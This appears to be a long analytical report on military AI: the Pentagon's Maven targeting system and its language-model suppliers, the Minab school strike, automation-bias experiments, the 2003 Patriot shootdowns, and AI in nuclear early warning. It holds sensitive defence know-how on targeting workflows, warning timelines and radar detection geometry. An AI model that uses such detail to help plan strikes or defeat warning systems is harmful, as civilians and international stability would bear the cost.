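Speed has military value because targets move. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres per hour can be 120 kilometres away after 180 minutes but only 48 after 72. A faster process can also leave more time for care. In the example, the staff could spend another 20 minutes having a second analyst examine the launcher and still finish in 92 minutes, about half the original time. Commanders choose whether to use the time this way, and the published speed figures do not show what they chose.

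### Connecting the rest of the military

Maven is part of a larger American effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to let American and allied forces share data and act on it across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 with the slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. CJADC2's progress is hard to judge because it is a concept with no single product or final state.

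In April 2025 GAO criticised the Pentagon for having no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress. An October 2024 document had listed 12 functions that the connected systems should perform, such as tracking targets over time and sharing data with allies. This made the aim clearer, but the Air Force, Army and Navy were still pursuing separate programmes, and several regional and specialist commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. GAO also found that units did not widely share the lessons of their experiments, so others risked solving the same problems again.

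Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. The Pentagon often classifies data so restrictively that people who need it cannot get it, and suppliers build systems with proprietary connections that other software cannot use. Officials knew of no one working on several of these problems, and the team in charge of CJADC2 told GAO that it lacked the authority to address them.

Such obstacles can cancel much of the time a better detector saves. If the launcher's image is too secret to share with the artillery unit that could hit the launcher, an officer may need another 30 minutes to clear a version for release, however fast the vision model is. The process in the example would then take 102 minutes instead of 72.

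The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly agreed with the third. GAO's website still listed all three as open in July 2026. GAO also lists the nuclear command and control system among the efforts whose contribution to CJADC2 is unclear, so decisions about connecting conventional systems may eventually affect the nuclear system too.

### From experiment to permanent programme

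On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record, with a lasting place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. He also moved oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). On 22 September, Harper still described the change as one Feinberg had directed the department to complete by the deadline.

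The platform had already spread far beyond its first users. Whitworth counted 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Palantir's contract ceiling rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for planning attacks.

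A permanent programme could remedy part of what GAO criticised, because more units would work on the same map. Stanley told Defense One that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). But each replacement leaves one fewer system to fall back on if Maven fails. Officials in several organisations had also warned GAO that the Pentagon could become locked in to certain vendors, because switching suppliers would take too much money and work. Feinberg's order makes funding more secure but does not by itself provide a framework for CJADC2 or make Palantir easier to replace.

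### Dependence on one language model

The military has already had to replace a major component of Maven during a war. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to make its models available on classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. The attack on Iran began the next day, while Maven was still using Claude.

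Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He told reporters that the supplier might also have fallen behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven. Michael said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". In October, several people told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon then said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. In the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown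 University, said such tools "are not just plug and play".

Sankar says that Maven now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google as well as open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own computers. That gives the military alternatives if one company withdraws or falls behind. It also creates work, because a prompt or assistant tuned for one model may behave differently with another. Michael reported that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. These comparisons do not show which model makes the fewest mistakes in intelligence work. The study of 71 language models showed that having several suppliers does not make the models' errors independent.

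All the models also need secure computing power. Mazol called this one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The Pentagon wants government-owned data centres and smaller computers close to the fighting, where units may have to keep working after losing contact with the rest of the network.

### Other countries

Russia introduced a system called Svod in early 2026, according to Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official writing in Asia Times. He says it combines satellite, drone and reconnaissance reports on one map and offers officers calculated options. Its purpose is similar to Maven's. Bryen names the vision and language models that Svod supposedly uses, but he cites no documents for this and gives no test results or timings. His article does not establish how widely Russian units use Svod or whether it has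 made them faster.

Communications may matter more than the choice of model. Bryen argues that Ukraine has an advantage because its forces can rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service that Russia finds hard to jam, while Russian forces have lost access to it. Ukraine also receives intelligence support from Western organisations, and Tom's Hardware reports that Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022. This makes it hard to compare Ukrainian and American software as if they had developed separately.

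Bryen describes Israel as having a mix of military units, such as the intelligence Unit 8200, and private companies. He places China well ahead of Russia in AI but notes that China lacks recent experience of war, so its developers must rely more on estimates of how their systems would perform in battle. He gives no figures for comparing the speed or accuracy of these countries' systems with Maven's.

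## Accuracy in operations and the limits of human checking

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Both figures come from tests, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Military Times, which also cites Bloomberg, attributes the data to the Pentagon and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather.

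The figures cover only one step, identifying objects such as tanks and aircraft in sensor data. Neither account gives the number of objects, the false-alarm probability or the time the analysts had. Maven's training images came mainly from deserts, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy in other environments. The figures are also at least two years old, so they cannot show how well the system's current models work. The strike totals from the Iran war do not show this either, because they leave out misidentified targets.

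Even these old figures show that detection depends on how the analyst and software are combined. Suppose the figures are detection probabilities, and an area holds 100 vehicles. If the analyst checks only what the software reports, the two together will find about 50 vehicles (84% of 60), far fewer than the 84 the analyst would find alone. If both search every image and the force follows up anything either reports, they will find about 94. Both results assume that vehicles the software misses are no harder than others for a person to see. In practice, the same vehicles are often difficult for both, which would bring the two results closer together.

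A military could estimate its wartime accuracy from reviews of its own strikes if those reviews recorded which software had contributed to each strike. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian casualties, has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select targets. When Airwars asked about a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, US Central Command said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Some of the missing evidence may therefore be classified and some may not exist.

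### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress cited in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In mid-October the report was still secret, and officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November midterms, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

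Reported death tolls differ. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, and CNN later quoted them as counting 168 children and 14 adults. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 pupils. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children.

The school building once stood inside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to an analysis of satellite images in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017. Just Security also mentions bright new paint. The school had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

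None of this reached the American target database, in which each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The automated replacement is years late. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. US Senator Tim Kaine (2026) has asked the Pentagon why staff kept revalidating the school as a target.

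The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall, entrances and play area were already there. If the figure is right, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation, because a careful look at those pictures could also have raised doubts.

Staff had little time to review targets carefully before the attack. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's reconstruction, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on the same reporting.

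CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and did so for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command ordered vetting for Minab. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

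The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the school. Such teams map the people and buildings around a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists them among the improvements US forces had made in recent years, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that each target is lawful.

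The target still passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said confidence that it was a military site remained high throughout. The reviewers all began with the same wrong entry, so their checks were not independent.

### What part the software played

The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them during the planning. Military Times adds that Claude helped rank them and drafted legal justifications for strikes. But no published evidence shows that Maven or Claude put the school on the target list, or that AI chose it without people. Hundreds of locations were added to the list in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that he would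 be surprised if the site had not already been on an older list.

The clearest link to AI is that some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as Hindustan Times reported, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies.

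The new tools suggest that the earlier version did not check the age of records, which supports Palantir's account in one respect. They also make the staff's reliance on Maven look more dangerous. People who believe that software makes this check will take the absence of a warning to mean that a record is current, even if the software never checked.

Former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists, who they said had missed the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared far more images or searched the internet. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test in which Maven received the same records and found the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon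 adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery was common in operations and that a targeting officer should treat the first pictures as "just the start".

Mistaken strikes also happened before these systems existed in their present form. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites the 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. The 2015 attack came two years before Project Maven began.

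Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues instead that looking for an isolated AI mistake is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. The preparation time supports this argument, since staff could hardly have assembled so many targets in a few days without software that turned hours of work into minutes. A shorter list would have left more time for each entry. But the software did not require commanders to attack on that scale. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

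On the public evidence, the wrong database entry and the decision to bypass warnings contributed directly to the strike, while AI contributed indirectly, through the pace of the work and the trust that staff placed in Maven. The inquiry could change this assessment. Several of the articles cited here retell one Bloomberg investigation, so they are not independent evidence. CNN's sources offer some separate support, since they also described outdated data and a surveillance tool whose findings never reached the database.

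### Automation bias and undue distrust

The staff's reported reliance on Maven resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a lorry that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it.

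In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured how often students missed events while monitoring instruments in a simulated flight (*Does automation bias decision-making?*). Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to most events. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid, who relied on the instruments alone, responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

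Undue distrust is the opposite error, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement. Suppose software sorts vehicles into launchers and lorries and is right 90% of the time, while an analyst working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, 100 vehicles will divide on average as follows:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 72 | 18 |
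| Software wrong | 8 | 2 |

An analyst who always defers to the software gets 90 right, and one who always ignores it gets 80. The two disagree about 26 vehicles, of which the software is right about 18 and the analyst about the other eight. To do better than the software alone, the analyst must overrule it in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. Choosing correctly every time would give 98 correct answers. The software's stated confidence might help with that choice, but not if it is as badly calibrated as that of the Air Force's experimental program in 2021.

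*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined both errors through an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones and then identified a series of aircraft. After giving a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied what they told participants about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They mainly measured whether participants switched answers.

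The participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also mattered. The results on knowledge suggest that a short introductory course might lead some users from distrusting AI to trusting it too much, but the experiment did not test this. It compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone in AI.

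Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a decision to use force in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a drone simulation briefly saw images, classified each target as an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its objections contained no information. Participants still reversed their decision in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

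Neither team set out to recruit serving officers or trained intelligence analysts. Professionals might be more careful because they know the equipment better and are accountable for the result, but time pressure and months of using the same software might make them less careful. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that commanders and weapon operators may defer too readily to algorithms even though their task is to verify targets independently. This warning is consistent with the experiments but does not measure how often this happens in an operations centre.

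In the Minab case, staff who expected Maven to find stale data trusted a machine too much, while commanders who bypassed database warnings trusted a machine too little or put speed first. Advice to "trust the software less" would have helped with the first problem but made the second worse.

Readers can also trust written intelligence too much. In the spring of 2026, a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military, which began to plan a response. The report was false, and staff had used AI in preparing it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. To check such a report, a reader has to trace each claim to its source, which takes time and may require access the reader does not have.

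### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews acting on automated recommendations killed friendly aircrew long before neural networks entered military service. The American Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, using rules that engineers wrote. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

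The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the operators received no valid signal identifying it as friendly. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the classification rules for such missiles were too broad. If the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

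On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. The crews again formally took part in the decision but had almost no information from outside the system. A crew in full contact with the wider air-defence network could have asked whether friendly aircraft were nearby, but the battery that hit the Tornado was operating without its full communications equipment. The British inquiry counted this among the causes.

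Friendly aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units. It reasoned that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of misclassification was likely to lead to a shootdown. A crew with one minute and one radar picture would have found it hard to catch the rare mistake among so many correct classifications.

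These cases are more than 20 years old and are weak evidence of how accurate today's recognition software is. They are more useful for understanding the crew's position. An incoming missile would have killed the crew if they had hesitated too long, so orders to be more sceptical could also have led to deaths. They needed another source of information that they could check within a minute.

### When a human check adds protection

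A reviewer adds protection by catching errors that earlier steps missed. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Five of the errors are visible in the target file, for example because two documents contradict each other. The other five appear only in newer imagery or local records. If five reviewers read the file and each catches 80% of the visible errors, together they will almost certainly find all five, but they will find none of the others, and neither would a sixth reader. One reviewer who consults newer sources and catches 80% of all the errors will miss two.

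If a reviewer would approve the launcher label whether or not it was correct, the approval has a likelihood ratio of one and, by Bayes' rule, leaves the odds that the label is correct unchanged. Five such approvals may still look like strong confirmation to the commander. At Minab, a current satellite image, a web search or a call to someone who knew the town would have provided better evidence than another approval.

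The usual American procedure for reviewing targets may miss outdated images. Former officials told Albergotti that people look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice something odd, can ask for software to compare old and new images of the site. But a reviewer with an outdated picture has little reason to find it odd, so the comparison may never be requested. Running it on every target would mean it no longer depended on a reviewer's suspicion. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps could also flag anomalies. A person would need to follow these up, since a public map can be out of date too and an opponent can add false entries.

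Such follow-up takes time and staff. If an independent check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work. Ten people working 12 hours a day could finish in a little over four days, while one person would need about six weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much cutting a team from ten to one can slow checking in the days before a war. The Israeli military has said that it and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike in Iran, so another 500 would not have been excessive. The staff would have to be hired before a crisis began, but Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

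A reviewer also needs the authority to stop a strike. The analyst who spotted the changes at Minab in 2019 could record them but evidently could not remove the site from the list. Senator Kaine has asked which formal procedures let analysts report doubts and what happens to a target afterwards. One possible rule would suspend a target when a doubt is documented, until someone resolves it with new evidence. Commanders could still overrule the reviewer in an emergency, but they would have to give a reason and sign it.

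Too many warnings would make that rule harder to uphold. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 entries are old enough to trigger a warning, and all ten wrong targets are among them. Only 1.7% of the warnings would then flag a wrong target, so a commander who bypassed them all would usually be right and might conclude from experience that they are a nuisance. Staff could start with the warnings that matter most, such as those for sites beside homes or for buildings that once belonged to a larger compound. If anyone had compared the old and new layouts, they would have seen that the school in Minab met both descriptions.

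People can adjust their trust in software only if they learn when it was wrong, as soldiers did in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. At Minab the feedback was slow and reached few people. American forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages, and in the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and that Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that the two could not take place at once. Either way, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

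Exercises can provide feedback sooner. Organisers could add targets with known errors to the list, with some errors visible in the file and others only in newer sources, and count how many of these targets the reviewers stop. They could also include correct targets with weak-looking evidence, because a team that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Repeating the exercise with half the time for each target would show how much less accurate reviewers become when they have less time.

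## How nuclear early warning works and where AI enters it

The people who watch for a nuclear attack have only minutes to judge whether a machine is right, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. But they can compare two very different kinds of sensor before anyone acts, which the battery that shot down the Tornado could not do. American missile warning depends on this comparison, and most proposals for AI in early warning aim to make it faster or more certain.

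### From the missile's plume to the president

The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for three to five minutes and produce a hot plume that infrared satellites can detect. The United States mainly uses its Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) for this. When the engines stop, the plume disappears, and radar has to follow the much cooler warhead. American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, and others in Massachusetts and California scan for missiles launched from submarines.

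The table gives a timeline for a missile that takes 30 minutes to reach the United States. The times are rough estimates based on how such missiles fly, not official figures, and some steps can overlap.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The missile rises above any cloud, and a satellite detects its plume |
| 1–2 | Software links successive detections into a track and estimates where the missile is heading |
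| 2–5 | Operators judge whether the track is real, and duty officers at several command centres start a conference |
| 8–10 | A radar picks up the missile and supports or contradicts the satellites |
| 10–13 | Senior commanders join the conference and brief the president |
| 13–20 | The president decides, and command centres authenticate and send any order |
| 30 | The warhead arrives |

Radar comes in late because the Earth's curvature hides the missile. A radar on the ground can see an object at height *h* only within this distance, measured along the surface:

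distance = *R* × arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*))

*R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. The distance is about 1,600 kilometres at a height of 200 kilometres, roughly where the engines stop, and about 3,000 kilometres at a height of 800 kilometres. A missile launched 5,000 kilometres from the radar would therefore come into view after roughly eight minutes.

No software can shorten that wait. If machine learning cut the time to form a track from 60 seconds to ten, leaders would gain at most 50 seconds. The Federation of American Scientists thinks clearer data could help more. If operators could be sure of a warning sooner, more people could confer, and for longer.

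One report puts the total warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the missile's launch point and trajectory. A missile launched from a nearby submarine could leave only minutes.

Accounts differ on how much evidence is needed to start the warning process. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that software raises an alert when the data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. They add that the American system raises one only if two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Federation of American Scientists, however, suggests that data from SBIRS satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. The two accounts may describe different stages, since officers can start to confer about a satellite detection while they wait for radar.

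The conferences become more serious as the evidence grows. In the early ones, officers assess the warning data. The president, the defence secretary and senior commanders then join a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and coordinate a response. If the president orders a nuclear strike, a final conference is held to oversee the order's transmission.

The president has to decide within these minutes only if the United States wants to fire its land-based missiles before the attacker's warheads can destroy them. It could instead wait for the first explosions, or for the whole attack to end, and retaliate with the forces that survive, including submarines at sea. The US government keeps secret which it would do.

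### What two kinds of sensor can confirm

Dual phenomenology means using two sensors that rely on different physics. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a missile plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar track. In 1960, echoes from the rising moon triggered a missile attack warning at a new American radar in Greenland, but an infrared satellite would have detected no plumes.

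When satellite and radar data match, they confirm that an object has left the ground under rocket power and is following a certain path. They cannot show whether its warhead is nuclear, which matters for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, such as those armed with China's DF-ZF hypersonic glider. The United States also has sensors on its GPS satellites that detect nuclear explosions, but these can show that a warhead is nuclear only after it has detonated.

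The sensors also cannot show why a missile was launched. A deliberate attack, an unauthorised launch and an accident would all produce the same plume and track. Software can calculate where a ballistic warhead will land because it coasts along a predictable curve, but a hypersonic glider can turn on the way, so its target may be uncertain.

In some directions there may be no second sensor to confirm an attack. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which left it more exposed to missiles from the south. In 2021 China tested a glider that travelled partly through orbit, a method that could let a weapon approach from that side. A satellite would still detect the launch, but the main radars might not be able to confirm it.

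Comparing satellite and radar reports also gives no protection against a fault in the systems that handle those reports. Two of the best-known false alarms began in those systems.

### Where four false alarms began

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Training data designed to look like a realistic attack had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and ended the alarm within minutes. They had held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

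Better recognition software would not have prevented this alarm. A program trained to recognise the pattern of a Soviet attack might even have confirmed it. The remedy was to keep exercises off the live system, or to give every message a "real" or "simulated" label that nobody could remove by accident.

On 3 June 1980, a communications fault caused a false missile alarm. Screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more, while NORAD's screens showed no attack. To test its links, NORAD constantly sent messages that reported zero missiles, and a failed chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. After bomber crews had started their engines, officers concluded that the alarm was false because the numbers on different screens were inconsistent and the sensor stations reported no launches.

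In both cases the satellites and radars worked properly, but this helped only because officers checked with the sensor stations instead of relying on their screens. A language model summarising the data on those screens would have repeated the false warning. To add protection, it would need its own connection to the stations, or at least a way to detect when the screens at two command centres showed different data.

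The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 started with the sensor. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, the satellite and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like missile plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false, and ground radars then detected no missiles. He later explained that he doubted a real attack would begin with only five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system.

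Petrov stopped the alarm at the earliest point, before anyone above him had to decide with only minutes left. In a Foreign Affairs essay summarised in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, Erin Dumbacher credits his judgement alone with preventing disaster. That may go too far, since his superiors would still have had to act on the warning, and the radars would not have supported it.

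Machine learning might have helped more in 1983 than in the two American cases. A network trained on many images of sunlit cloud could learn to reject such reflections. But the Soviet system was new, so its engineers might not have had images of that rare alignment. Petrov used his knowledge of how the United States would probably begin a nuclear war, which the satellite data did not contain.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was large, had several stages and at first resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified the Russian government in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike.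 The alarm ended when the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

Dual phenomenology would not have solved this problem, because the rocket was real and an infrared satellite would also have seen it. The crews did not have Norway's launch notice. A program that compared each new track with a list of announced launches could have found the explanation in seconds, without machine learning, if someone had entered the notice.

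### Warning systems in other countries

Russia, like the United States, has a Cold War network that links hundreds of sites on the ground, in the air and in space and serves a single decision-maker. It also has Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union designed to pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter is a means of retaliating when warning has failed or come too late. It dates from the 1980s, so it is not evidence that Russia uses modern AI for nuclear decisions. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, covers why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

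China's system is simpler and newer. Saltini and colleagues point out that China can install modern technology quickly because it has little Cold War equipment to adapt. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the most detailed account of the sensors. China is thought to be developing warning satellites and radars to detect targets beyond the horizon and low-flying cruise missiles. Regional command posts would analyse the data, but an order to use nuclear weapons would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units.

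China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that is prepared to absorb a strike and retaliate later can accept slower warning. But a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building. Together, these could allow it to launch before an attacker's missiles arrived.

India also has a no-first-use policy, and only a political council led by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to their political capitals. This simplifies control, but it raises the worry that a single failure or strike could disable the whole system. Their missiles would also travel much shorter distances than those in the American example, so neither country could count on eight minutes before radar confirmed a launch.

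### New software for American missile warning

In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted new missile-warning software for use by the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. The software is part of the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) programme, which modernises the ground systems that process data from infrared satellites. The software works at the start of the warning sequence, where a computer picks out a missile's plume from the background and turns it into a track.

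The developer, SciTec (2025), says that FORGE uses artificial intelligence and machine learning "throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the software. It also claims that the system is dramatically more sensitive and lets crews detect more threats, including stealthier ones, sooner and track them for longer. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, describes similar improvements in processing, tracking and speed, but its announcement does not mention AI.

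The two accounts are compatible, since the command may have cared more about the results than the method. But SciTec had a commercial reason to stress AI, because ten days before its announcement it had revealed that Firefly Aerospace planned to buy it. The phrase "AI/ML throughout the stack" also does not specify what the models do. They might remove cloud from an image, match a plume to a missile type or select which detections reach an operator. A mistake in the last task would be much harder for the crew to notice.

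Neither organisation has published a detection or false-alarm probability for FORGE. Greater sensitivity may also bring more false alarms from fires and reflections, just as a lower radar threshold can. An officer of the squadron said the software allows more accurate warning messages but gave no figures. The September delivery was only one stage of the programme, and SciTec planned four more major ones over the following two years.

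In the same month, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. But if SciTec's description of FORGE is right, machine learning had already entered one of the five functions of NC3, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy lists detection and warning among them. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, had also told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of bringing it into "the nuclear systems architecture".

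Shanahan's claim fits the decision to launch better than it fits the processing of satellite images. The disagreement is also partly about terminology, because automation in early warning is much older than modern machine learning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing systems semi-automated. According to Saltini and colleagues, software already characterises threats from sensor data, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, and composes launch messages once a person has decided to launch. Engineers could write all of these programs with fixed rules. With machine learning, nobody writes the rule that separates a missile plume from a cloud, so nobody can check it line by line.

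Changes to the satellites will increase demand for such software. SBIRS relies on a few large satellites, which General John Hyten, one of Cotton's predecessors, called "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is adding many smaller ones in different orbits to make the whole system harder to blind. They will produce far more data, and its quality will vary. SBIRS is formally certified for nuclear missions, but some of the newer systems may contribute warning data without that certification. The Federation of American Scientists asks how much weight lower-quality data should carry in a decision that might involve nuclear weapons. A fusion program would have to assign a numerical weight to every report.

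### Other uses of AI

In the next table, "fielded" means that people already use a system, "in development" covers research, tests and contracts, and "proposed" means that officials or analysts have suggested a use. The table draws on Saalman's survey, on a June 2026 interview with Scharre and Depp (2026), two American researchers who study AI and nuclear stability, and on The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*.

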